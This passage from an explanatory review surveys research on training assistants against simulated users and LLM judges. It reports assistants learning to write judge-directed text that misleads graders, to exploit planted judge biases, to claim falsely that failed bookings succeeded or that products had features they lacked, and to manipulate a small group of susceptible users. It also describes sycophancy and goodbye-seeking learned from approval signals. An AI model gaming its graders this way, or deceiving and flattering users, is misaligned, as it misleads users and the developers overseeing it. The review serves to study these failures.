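Assistants can raise their scores considerably by claiming that their replies are correct or comply with the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched for replies that made such claims and found that they scored 0.83 on average. When a language model regraded them with instructions not to reward the claims by themselves, the average fell to 0.42. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites earlier work in which assistants learned to write long self-evaluations that fooled the models grading them.

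In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much more elaborate form of this exploitation. Following the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, they treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate those scores. Some judges scored responses immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used GRPO to train assistants against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

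When the training judge scored immediately, most assistants eventually earned full marks from it while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, however, gold scores rose as well, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

The best-performing assistant, based on Llama 3.1 8B, stopped doing what users asked and learned to write text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of the reply. The scores had suggested that the reasoning judges solved the problem, but when the researchers read the assistant's replies, they found this pattern consistently across the more than 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it did not help.

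The replies also fooled a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared pairs of replies. On its creative writing section, this assistant beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Another version, trained with a reasoning judge that compared replies in pairs, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on both creative writing and difficult prompts. Assistants built on two other base models did not score as high.

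Text that fooled the training judge also fooled the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, probably because the two shared weaknesses. The small reasoning judges used in training had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and imitating that reasoning may have given them the same weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, the assistants fooled only the training judge and their gold scores stayed low.

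None of these judges simulated a particular user, but the closing note in the restaurant reply suggests that profile-based judges are vulnerable to a mild form of the same trick. Dorota would also notice this exploit sooner than the others. She might enjoy a letter that blames her manager or put up with one that is too long, but she could see at once that she couldn't send a text addressed to a judge.

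### Which errors training finds first

Researchers need to know an error in advance to see when an assistant discovers it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted errors in a judge. They added 0.5 to a reply's ordinary score whenever it contained a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise of itself. They then used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions.

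The assistant learned to exploit the planted error in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. In the instruction-following runs, it began exploiting the chosen words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. The more often a feature had appeared in good replies during the first 60 steps, the earlier the assistant began exploiting it. Successful replies had slightly higher odds of containing the chosen words than unsuccessful ones (an odds ratio of 1.09) and about half the odds of containing self-praise (0.53).

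Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a feature tends to appear in good replies, rewarding those replies makes it more common, which gives the assistant many chances to earn the bonus. For a feature that mostly appears in bad replies, the bonus must first outweigh their low scores. Once the assistant had found one of the judge's errors, the rewarded feature usually spread quickly. The format was an exception, probably because the small model had trouble producing it. Even when told to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

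The results of the self-praise run can be misleading. The assistant scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for one trained without the planted error. But on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares replies, it scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained assistant scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some exploits also raise the scores given by the benchmark's judge.

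Agreement, detail and the occasional mention of nursing occur in good letters to Dorota, so by this account an assistant should learn to exploit a judge's bias toward them early in training. Text written for the judge should come later, if at all. It took hundreds of steps to take hold in both experiments that produced it and tracked its timing. Steps are not directly comparable between experiments, but a run of only 100 steps, like those of Zhang and colleagues, could easily end before such text appeared.

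## Do real users prefer assistants trained against simulated ones?

Suh and colleagues tested this directly and found that people's preferences depended on how the simulated user was made. Training with a role-playing simulator raised an assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained version no better than the original. They did prefer, by a modest margin, a version trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages.

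Even with a sound judge, a simulator whose users are always clear and patient gives the assistant no practice with people who aren't.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained the same small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, once with each of four simulators. They kept the two judges, the rubric and the training algorithm the same. All four simulators used the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the runs differed only in how that model was made to act as a user.

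In the most common method, role-play, the model receives a goal and instructions to behave like a human user, for example by being vague at first and making occasional mistakes. It writes every message, including the first. A second simulator starts from a real user's opening message and role-plays the rest. A third does the same but also receives a randomly chosen persona. These personas describe only a manner, such as impatience or careless typing, so the persona conditioning is limited.

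The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the fourth simulator on the user messages from about 269,000 English conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Like the second and third simulators, it starts from a real opening message. Its later messages can be ambiguous or leave out information the assistant needs. It usually stops where the real user stopped, whereas the role-playing simulators almost never end a conversation.

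Suppose the assistant's first letter for Dorota is too long. A role-played Dorota might thank the assistant and ask for a version under 150 words that still mentions the handover. The real Dorota might type "shorter" or close the window. An assistant that has only practiced with role-played users is used to clear instructions for the next draft.

### What 283 people chose

In the user study, 283 people recruited online each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They picked a topic, answered a few questions about it, then wrote with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns. At every turn they saw two replies side by side, chose one and explained why, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

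The study compared the original assistant with two versions of it, one trained against the basic role-play simulator and one against the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair. Ties count as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no preference.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play-trained vs. original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
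| Fine-tuned-simulator-trained vs. original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned-simulator-trained vs. role-play-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

In the first result, the score rose by 20 points while satisfaction stayed roughly flat. The interval is consistent with a change of a few points in either direction, so the result doesn't show that satisfaction fell. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations, but participants saw only a version from around the point where the score leveled off. The study would therefore have missed an early rise in satisfaction followed by a fall, which is the pattern Gao and colleagues found in their gold scores.

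The participants' reasons suggest that training with role-play exchanged one set of strengths for another. People who chose the role-play-trained assistant liked its thoroughness, complete drafts and clean structure, but others found it stiff and thought it used too many bullet points. The original assistant gave short, direct answers, which suited people who wanted a brief post, though it sometimes lost track of earlier details. The strengths gained in training seem very similar to the length and polish that judges tend to overrate.

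People described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more engaged. One participant wrote that it "feels more personal and natural," while the role-play-trained assistant seemed generic and repetitive. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator lost when people wanted a short answer or needed a strict format, and some found it too literary.

### Did personas or a larger simulator help?

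The user study did not include the assistant trained with personas, so the evidence about it comes from WildBench, a benchmark made from 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation. Three held-out judges vote on whether the reply satisfies each item on a checklist written for that conversation. The checklists average about 11 items.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate over the original |
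|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-play with a real opening message and a persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Suh and colleagues conclude that methods such as persona conditioning improve the trained assistant but don't close the gap to the fine-tuned simulator. The remaining gap is well supported, since the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the persona version 58.5% of the time. But the personas may have added little. Most of the improvement over basic role-play came with the real opening messages, and the version with personas beat the version without them only 51.0% of the time, well within the margin of error.

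Some of the 57.3% preference in the user study may come from training on real opening messages rather than on more realistic user replies later in the conversation. The training of the two assistants that people compared differed in both, because basic role-play invents the opening too. On WildBench, real openings alone account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two assistants.

People did not rate the persona version, but its 61.3% on WildBench might have shrunk to a small lead or none with them. Both assistants with results on both tests had a smaller lead over the original with people than on WildBench (50.6% instead of 55.4%, and 58.1% instead of 68.4%). This is only a rough guide because the tasks differed. However, the leads probably didn't shrink because the test with people covered only writing. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantage over basic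 role-play in creative writing, at 12.9 points, while the difference in mathematics and coding was not statistically significant.

Using a more capable model to play the user did not reliably help. The researchers replaced the model behind the persona simulator with the newer Qwen3, at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% before. Neither was a statistically significant improvement. A better language model writes more fluent messages, which can make it less like real users, whose messages often aren't fluent.

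Size did help the fine-tuned simulator. Assistants trained against its 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the checklist items. The step from 7 to 14 billion made no clear difference, so the evidence for this trend comes mostly from the largest model. Even the smallest fine-tuned simulator led to a higher checklist score than the largest role-playing one.

The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, having it write the next reply in real WildChat conversations, with the same judges and algorithm. It satisfied 61.0% of checklist items, more than any of the three assistants trained with the 14-billion-parameter role-playing simulators. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to fixed, real conversations. Still, developers who already have real conversations may get more from training on them directly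 than from having a model simulate new ones.

Repeating the main WildBench comparison with an even smaller assistant (1.5 billion parameters) produced the same ranking of simulators. This makes it less likely that the ranking came from one lucky training run.

### How the assistants did with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator, including one that was not used to train any of the assistants. They fine-tuned this held-out simulator on a later set of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. Each row below is a test simulator, and each column is a differently trained assistant. Scores run from 0 to 100.

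| Simulator used for testing | Original | Role-play | Real opening | Persona | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores can be compared within a row, where only the assistant changes, but not between rows, because some simulators are easier to talk to than others.

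In the top row, the assistants trained with basic role-play and with the fine-tuned simulator score 88.5 and 88.7, so a developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have called them equal. When tested with the fine-tuned simulator, they differ by 9.6 points, and people also preferred the assistant that scored higher on that test. The assistant trained on real openings plus role-play also fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, while the gap stayed about the same in conversations with the simulator used to train it.

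The researchers suggest that testing with unfamiliar simulators can be a practical substitute for testing with people. This worked for ranking the assistants in the user study, but it would have been misleading about whether training had helped at all. The role-play-trained assistant still scored 12 points above the original with both fine-tuned simulators, yet people had no preference between the two assistants.

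Unrealistic messages can explain why its gain shrank from 20 points to 12 when the simulator changed. They don't explain the remaining 12 as easily, because the fine-tuned simulator's messages are much closer to those of real users. But the two judges in this table also gave the reward during training, so some of the 12 points may come from qualities that these judges overrate and people don't care about, such as a tidy structure.

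The WildBench result fits this explanation. The role-play-trained assistant gained only 2.5 points with held-out judges and real conversations. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the two tests differ in other ways too, and a checklist is stricter than a score from 0 to 10.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence about the simulated messages and much less about the judges. Every run used the same judges, so their errors alone can't explain why people preferred one trained assistant over the other, though those errors may have inflated both assistants' scores. Neither judge simulated a particular user, so the experiment did not test the effect of a faulty model of one person's taste.

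### CollabLLM: a role-played user and a better result

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reported gains with real users after training an assistant with a role-played user. It is a natural comparison for the study by Suh and colleagues, who adapted its role-play instructions and scoring rubric and used the same three kinds of writing task.

In CollabLLM, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and Llama-3.1-8B is the assistant. The simulated user has a hidden goal, which in the writing task is a finished article. To value one reply, the system simulates the conversation up to two turns further, does this three times, and averages the results. The reward for each simulated conversation is

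task score − length penalty + interactivity score

The task score for writing measures how much the assistant's document overlaps with the user's hidden article. For programming, it records whether the code passes its tests, and for mathematics, whether the answer is right. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens in the conversation, up to 1. A language model gives the interactivity score, which rewards engagement and relevant questions.

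This reward favors questions that help later in the conversation. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes it at once and removes common words that the user wanted to keep. The trained assistant first asks about the details and then writes the correct code. A judge that rated each reply only on its immediate helpfulness preferred the untrained assistant's, which looked more complete.

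Wu and colleagues tested the result with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama, the same model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Each person had at least eight turns with one anonymous assistant and rated it from 1 to 10. The paper reports that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%. It also reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model and by 15.6% compared with the instructed one.

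The satisfaction figure of 17.6% probably makes the effect sound larger than it was. Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document very good (9 to 10), compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. The difference is exactly 17.6 percentage points, so the figure seems to be this gap, not an increase in the average rating. With about 67 people per assistant, the gap's margin of error is about 17 points.

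In *CollabLLM*, Microsoft's blog post about the same study, the trained assistant's average ratings on a 10-point scale were higher than those of the better of the two baselines by 0.12 for the document and 0.14 for the interaction. Groups of this size could easily produce such differences by chance unless people's ratings hardly varied.

In simulation, the judge gave one trained version 92 out of 100 for interactivity on the writing task, compared with 62 for the instructed model and 46 for the original. Its overlap with the hidden article rose much less, to 36.8 from 35.0 for the instructed model and 32.2 for the original. Although the judge scored it 30 points above the instructed model, people's ratings rose only slightly, if at all.

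### Why the two studies might differ

The results may not conflict much. The interval for the role-play-trained assistant in Suh and colleagues reaches 54.9%, so a small real gain is possible, and CollabLLM's advantage over its better baseline was small. People also made different judgments in the two studies. In one they chose between two replies side by side, and in the other they rated one assistant without seeing another. They could also rate a finished document higher without each reply being better.

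If CollabLLM's training did work better, the most plausible reason is its reward. Part of the reward was measured against a fixed article, a test of the code or a correct answer, which a persuasive reply can't change, and part penalized length. The reward in Suh and colleagues came entirely from judges rating helpfulness, so an assistant could raise it by producing whatever the judges liked.

CollabLLM's reward also encouraged the assistant to find out what the user wants, which people value when they have only a rough idea of what to write. One participant praised it for "asking questions and making you think of things you never thought of." A user of the original model complained that it just agreed with nearly everything. Even an unrealistic simulated user can teach an assistant to ask questions, as long as the user's answers improve the final document.

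The amount of optimization may matter too. Wu and colleagues built their initial training data from 500 simulated conversations per task and adjusted only a small set of added weights, though they trained some versions further. In runs of about 100,000 conversations, Suh and colleagues changed all of the assistant's weights and continued until the score leveled off. By the argument of the earlier sections, these longer runs gave the assistant more opportunity to find errors in its judges.

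A better user simulator is a less likely explanation. CollabLLM simulated users with GPT-4o-mini, while the later study used an open Qwen model, but switching to stronger simulators in the later study did not produce clearly better assistants. The assistants also differed in size, at 8 and 3 billion parameters. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two designs.

A reward like CollabLLM's is hard to build for Dorota's case. In CollabLLM's writing task, the simulated user already has the finished article, so a program can compare the assistant's document with it, but nobody has a finished letter that would get Dorota's warning removed. A developer could still penalize length and reward useful questions, but the reward would lack the part that a judge can't distort.

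### Simulated customers are easier to serve and to please

Neither training study had people and simulators carry out the same tasks with the same assistant. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison but did not train an assistant. It used tau-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an airline or shop assistant for help with tasks such as changing a booking or returning a purchase. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer across 165 tasks, all with the same assistant, based on GPT-5.2.

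The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at the start and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Polite expressions appeared in 49.0% of its messages and 15.3% of people's.

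In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier and the assistant asks for a name and ZIP code. The human customer typed only those two things, ran into an error, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same question in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the assistant. Their result comes from a different kind of conversation, but it supports Suh and colleagues' explanation of why role-play failed.

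By contrast, the assistant succeeded less often with four simulators that other researchers had fine-tuned to play users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated roles, not to greater realism. One of the four, UserLM, was also trained on WildChat. A simulator trained on open-ended chat may therefore help in that setting but play a customer poorly, a limit that Suh and colleagues also expect.

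Instructing a simulated user to behave more like a person gave mixed results. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index. This was a small test of one model and one set of instructions, but it suggests why adding personas might do little for training, since a persona can correct one habit and exaggerate another.

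The simulators also rated the assistant more generously than people did. GPT-5.1, which the paper examines closely, overrated the assistant's overall performance by 18% of the rating scale and how human it seemed by 55%. It also exaggerated how willing a customer would be to use the assistant again. But it was slightly harsher than people about whether the task had been completed, even though the abstract describes simulated feedback as uniformly more positive.

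A judge that overrates every reply by the same amount would not mislead training, which depends only on the differences between scores. People rated only one assistant, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.1 would have scored a worse assistant above a better one.

People also disagreed with the benchmark's measure of success, a program that checks whether the company's database ended up in the expected state. They said the task had succeeded in 70.6% of the cases the program recorded as failures, and called it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the cases it recorded as successes.

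Zhou and colleagues treat this mainly as a weakness of the program, which can miss valid solutions and in which other researchers have found errors. But customers can be wrong too. Someone who is told that a refund has gone through will probably report success even if no money is on its way. Dorota's opinion of a letter has the same limitation, since she gives it before her manager has replied.

### The missing test with the same person

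None of these three studies trained an assistant on a model of one person and then asked that person what they thought of it. Suh and colleagues took their simulated users' goals from WildChat, but other people took part in the user study. CollabLLM's simulated users had the goal of reproducing existing articles, while its participants wrote about topics from a list. The customers in the tau-bench study were playing roles the researchers gave them, so they had no stake in whether the air purifier was returned.

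The results therefore show how well simulated conversations prepare an assistant for people in general. Realistic messages helped with that, but they may be less important for a judge that knows Dorota's history and scores letters on her behalf. Such a judge can be wrong about her even if the simulated Dorota types exactly as she does, and it can be right about her even if its training conversations sound artificial.

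A test with the same person would start with a judge built from Dorota's own history. She would then compare letters from three assistants without knowing which was which: the original, one optimized against her judge, and, as a control, one optimized against a judge built from someone else's history. If Dorota liked both optimized assistants equally, the training had improved the letters in general but had not fitted them to her. If she preferred the one optimized against the other person's judge, her own judge's predictions about her had made the letters worse for her.

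## Can real users approve more and still be served worse?

Asking Dorota to compare letters would show whether she prefers the optimized ones, but not whether they get her warning removed. A high score from the judge that simulates her can mislead a developer in two ways. The judge may mispredict what she would approve of, as with the letter that keeps mentioning nursing. Or it may correctly predict that she would approve of a letter that doesn't serve her interests, as with the one that blames her manager.

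Asking the real Dorota would expose the nurse letter but not the one that blames her manager. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the role-play-trained assistant's score rose but people's preference for it didn't, so asking people was enough to reveal a problem. If the score and people's satisfaction both rise, a developer needs another measure, such as whether the reply is true or what happened to the user afterwards.

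### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote product pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personas, who each compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained each model to write like the message the majority chose. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

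GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The approval gain is the trained model's win rate against the original minus 50 percentage points.

| Audience | Model | Approval gain | Messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Shoppers | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Voters | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
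| Voters | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media readers | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media readers | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Approval rose in all six cases and flagged content rose in nine of the ten measurements, but most of the increases are small. They look larger in the abstract because it reports relative changes. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the two come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single trained model.

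The checks were also crude. The disinformation check flags any number that isn't in the source, even a harmless one, and the populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back."

El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city. Approval rose again. Compared with the original models, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, averaged over both models and both training methods. Disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Disinformation on social media rose by 9.2%, but only because one of the four trained models produced much more of it. The harms that appear therefore depend a good deal on how the developer describes the audience.

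The test with real people covered only Llama's sales pitches. For 49 products, 38 participants saw a description from the trained model next to one from the original and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% that the simulated shoppers had predicted, so here the judge was right about what people would approve of. The reported significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

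The evidence that these people would have been served worse is much weaker. Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by about three pitches in 1,024, and it didn't rise at all in two of GPT-4o's three passes over the pitches. At that rate, only one or two of the 49 descriptions would have misrepresented the product, so false claims can't explain most of the preference. The study shows that approval gained in simulation can carry over to people and that training for approval can make some models less truthful, but not that people preferred the untruthful messages.

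### Satisfied shoppers who bought the wrong thing

A false sales pitch does harm only if someone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop in which a program could calculate how well each customer did. The assistant sees a table of prices and features for three products, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one product or leaves. The benefit to the customer, which the paper calls true utility, is

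- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature the customer needs
- the lowest price of any suitable product ÷ the price paid, if the product is suitable

Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and chose the better of two conversations. Liang and colleagues then used PPO to train a small assistant on those choices. When the simulated customers judged a conversation right after it ended, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. Utility eventually dropped below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two products had it when none did.

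A more lifelike simulated customer would not have prevented this, because any real person who had just been told that a product met their needs, and had no way to check, would probably be satisfied too.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues found that an assistant can learn to mislead one small group of users while treating everyone else well. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, repeatedly using the best- and worst-rated conversations as good and bad examples. They built four kinds of conversation:

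- In therapy talk, users want support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool fails, but only the assistant sees the error.
- In action advice, users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication.
- In political questions, users ask for the assistant's opinion in a way that reveals their own.

The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage the harmful habits, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the risks of bad decisions, and endorse extreme political views.

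At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behavior. This is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would welcome a hard truth. The researchers therefore made 98% of the users in therapy talk reward sound advice and only 2% reward harmful validation. The assistant saw notes about each user, including character traits that distinguished the two groups. After training, it gave most users appropriate advice but gave the 2% harmful advice.

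One pair of test conversations differed only in those traits. In both, a chef named Mateo writes that he shouted at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and that he wants to control his anger. When the notes describe him as independent, the assistant praises his courage and offers to help him find the causes. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should assert his dominance.

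In follow-up experiments, where half of the users were susceptible, the assistant could also learn to tell the groups apart by arbitrary traits, subtle differences in their first messages, or how they replied to its first answer.

This result matters for simulated user judges because persona conditioning can give an assistant the same kind of notes. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on ratings from hired annotators usually knows nothing about who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Training against a separate judge for each user, while showing the assistant that user's profile, removes this protection. An average over many users could also hide the damage, since a group of 2% would be about six people in a study of 283.

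Nobody knows how many real users respond well to harmful replies. Williams and colleagues instructed a small group of simulated users to do so, so their experiment shows what training does if such people exist. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The booking result, however, doesn't depend on a vulnerable group, because anyone who can't see the error might be pleased to hear that the booking went through.

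### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. These did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even at up to 75% of the data. They did improve the assistant's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the harm before the examples were added. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained assistant scored no worse on them than the original. A developer who relied on these tests could have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

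The second remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully from the training data. For this filter, the researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

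In booking assistance, filtering replaced one deception with another that was harder to detect. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking. In one conversation, a user who wants a weekend pass for a film festival wonders whether the subtitles will be tiring. The tool returns an error. The assistant trained with the filter doesn't mention the error, agrees that subtitles can be tiring, and suggests trying a shorter film or a trailer first. On its own, the reply looks like considerate advice, which is presumably why similar replies passed the filter.

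### Hearts from Meta's users

People who use Meta's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using these predictions and rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

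| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The reward model's average scores closely tracked the hearts that ten earlier versions of the chatbot had received (a correlation of 0.95), and the versions trained against it did receive more hearts.

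People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes when the user didn't want to stop. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it answers that it was nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

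Han and colleagues acknowledge that a heart is only a proxy for satisfaction. About one reply in a thousand receives one, so even the 28% increase amounts to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 replies, and the lack of a heart doesn't show whether a user was satisfied. Han and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. But that correlation comes from before any model had been trained to get hearts, so it may not hold after such training.

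The 16% drop also doesn't prove that people received less help, because the helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices. But the drops in both the helpfulness and safety scores contradict the paper's claim that the 28% gain came while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The evidence most strongly supports the narrower conclusion that training on correct predictions of real users' approval rewarded a habit that was useless or annoying in many of the conversations where it appeared.

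### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The account includes no measurements, so we can't tell from it how much of the problem came from the ratings.

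Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behavior even when user tests look good.

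The model passed a check with real users. That is consistent with people approving of something that serves them badly, though user feedback was also among the signals that led OpenAI to reverse course within days. OpenAI may have tested too few users, or asked them the wrong questions, to detect a dislike that some users already felt. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

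### Who decides what serves the user?

A serious objection to treating approval as a poor guide is that it lets developers replace users' judgment of their own interests with the developers' own. If Dorota is happy with a letter, she may care more about telling her manager what she thinks than about clearing her file. A developer who overrules her could easily be wrong about her priorities, and so could its expert testers.

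Some evidence suggests that people who choose agreeable assistants know what they are getting. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, but feeling understood is a reasonable thing to want from a conversation.

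Users can also have good reasons to rate an assistant low. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an assistant with an objective persona 3.66 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. The ordinary assistant did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones. An assistant that corrects people may be doing so rudely, in which case a low rating is fair, and a developer who dismissed every such rating as a wish for flattery would miss the rudeness.

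*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with Anthropic's Claude received thumbs-up ratings more often than average when they had a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. It leaves open whether those users were served worse. The paper suggests that the higher ratings may reveal a weakness of short-term preferences but could also reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

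The objection is strong when users know what they are choosing, but weak when their approval rests on a false belief. If the assistant tells Dorota that a letter blaming her manager will probably leave the warning in place, and she sends it anyway, the decision is hers. But if it lets her think the letter is her best chance of getting the warning removed, her high rating doesn't mean she would rather keep the warning. The customer who thought the product had 8K resolution and the user who thought the booking had gone through are in the same position. Respecting their judgment would mean asking them again once they knew the truth.

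Flattery is a harder case because it may contain no false statement to correct. In experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, rubrics for empathy and courtesy made assistants more agreeable, and people do value both qualities.

### Ratings after the outcome

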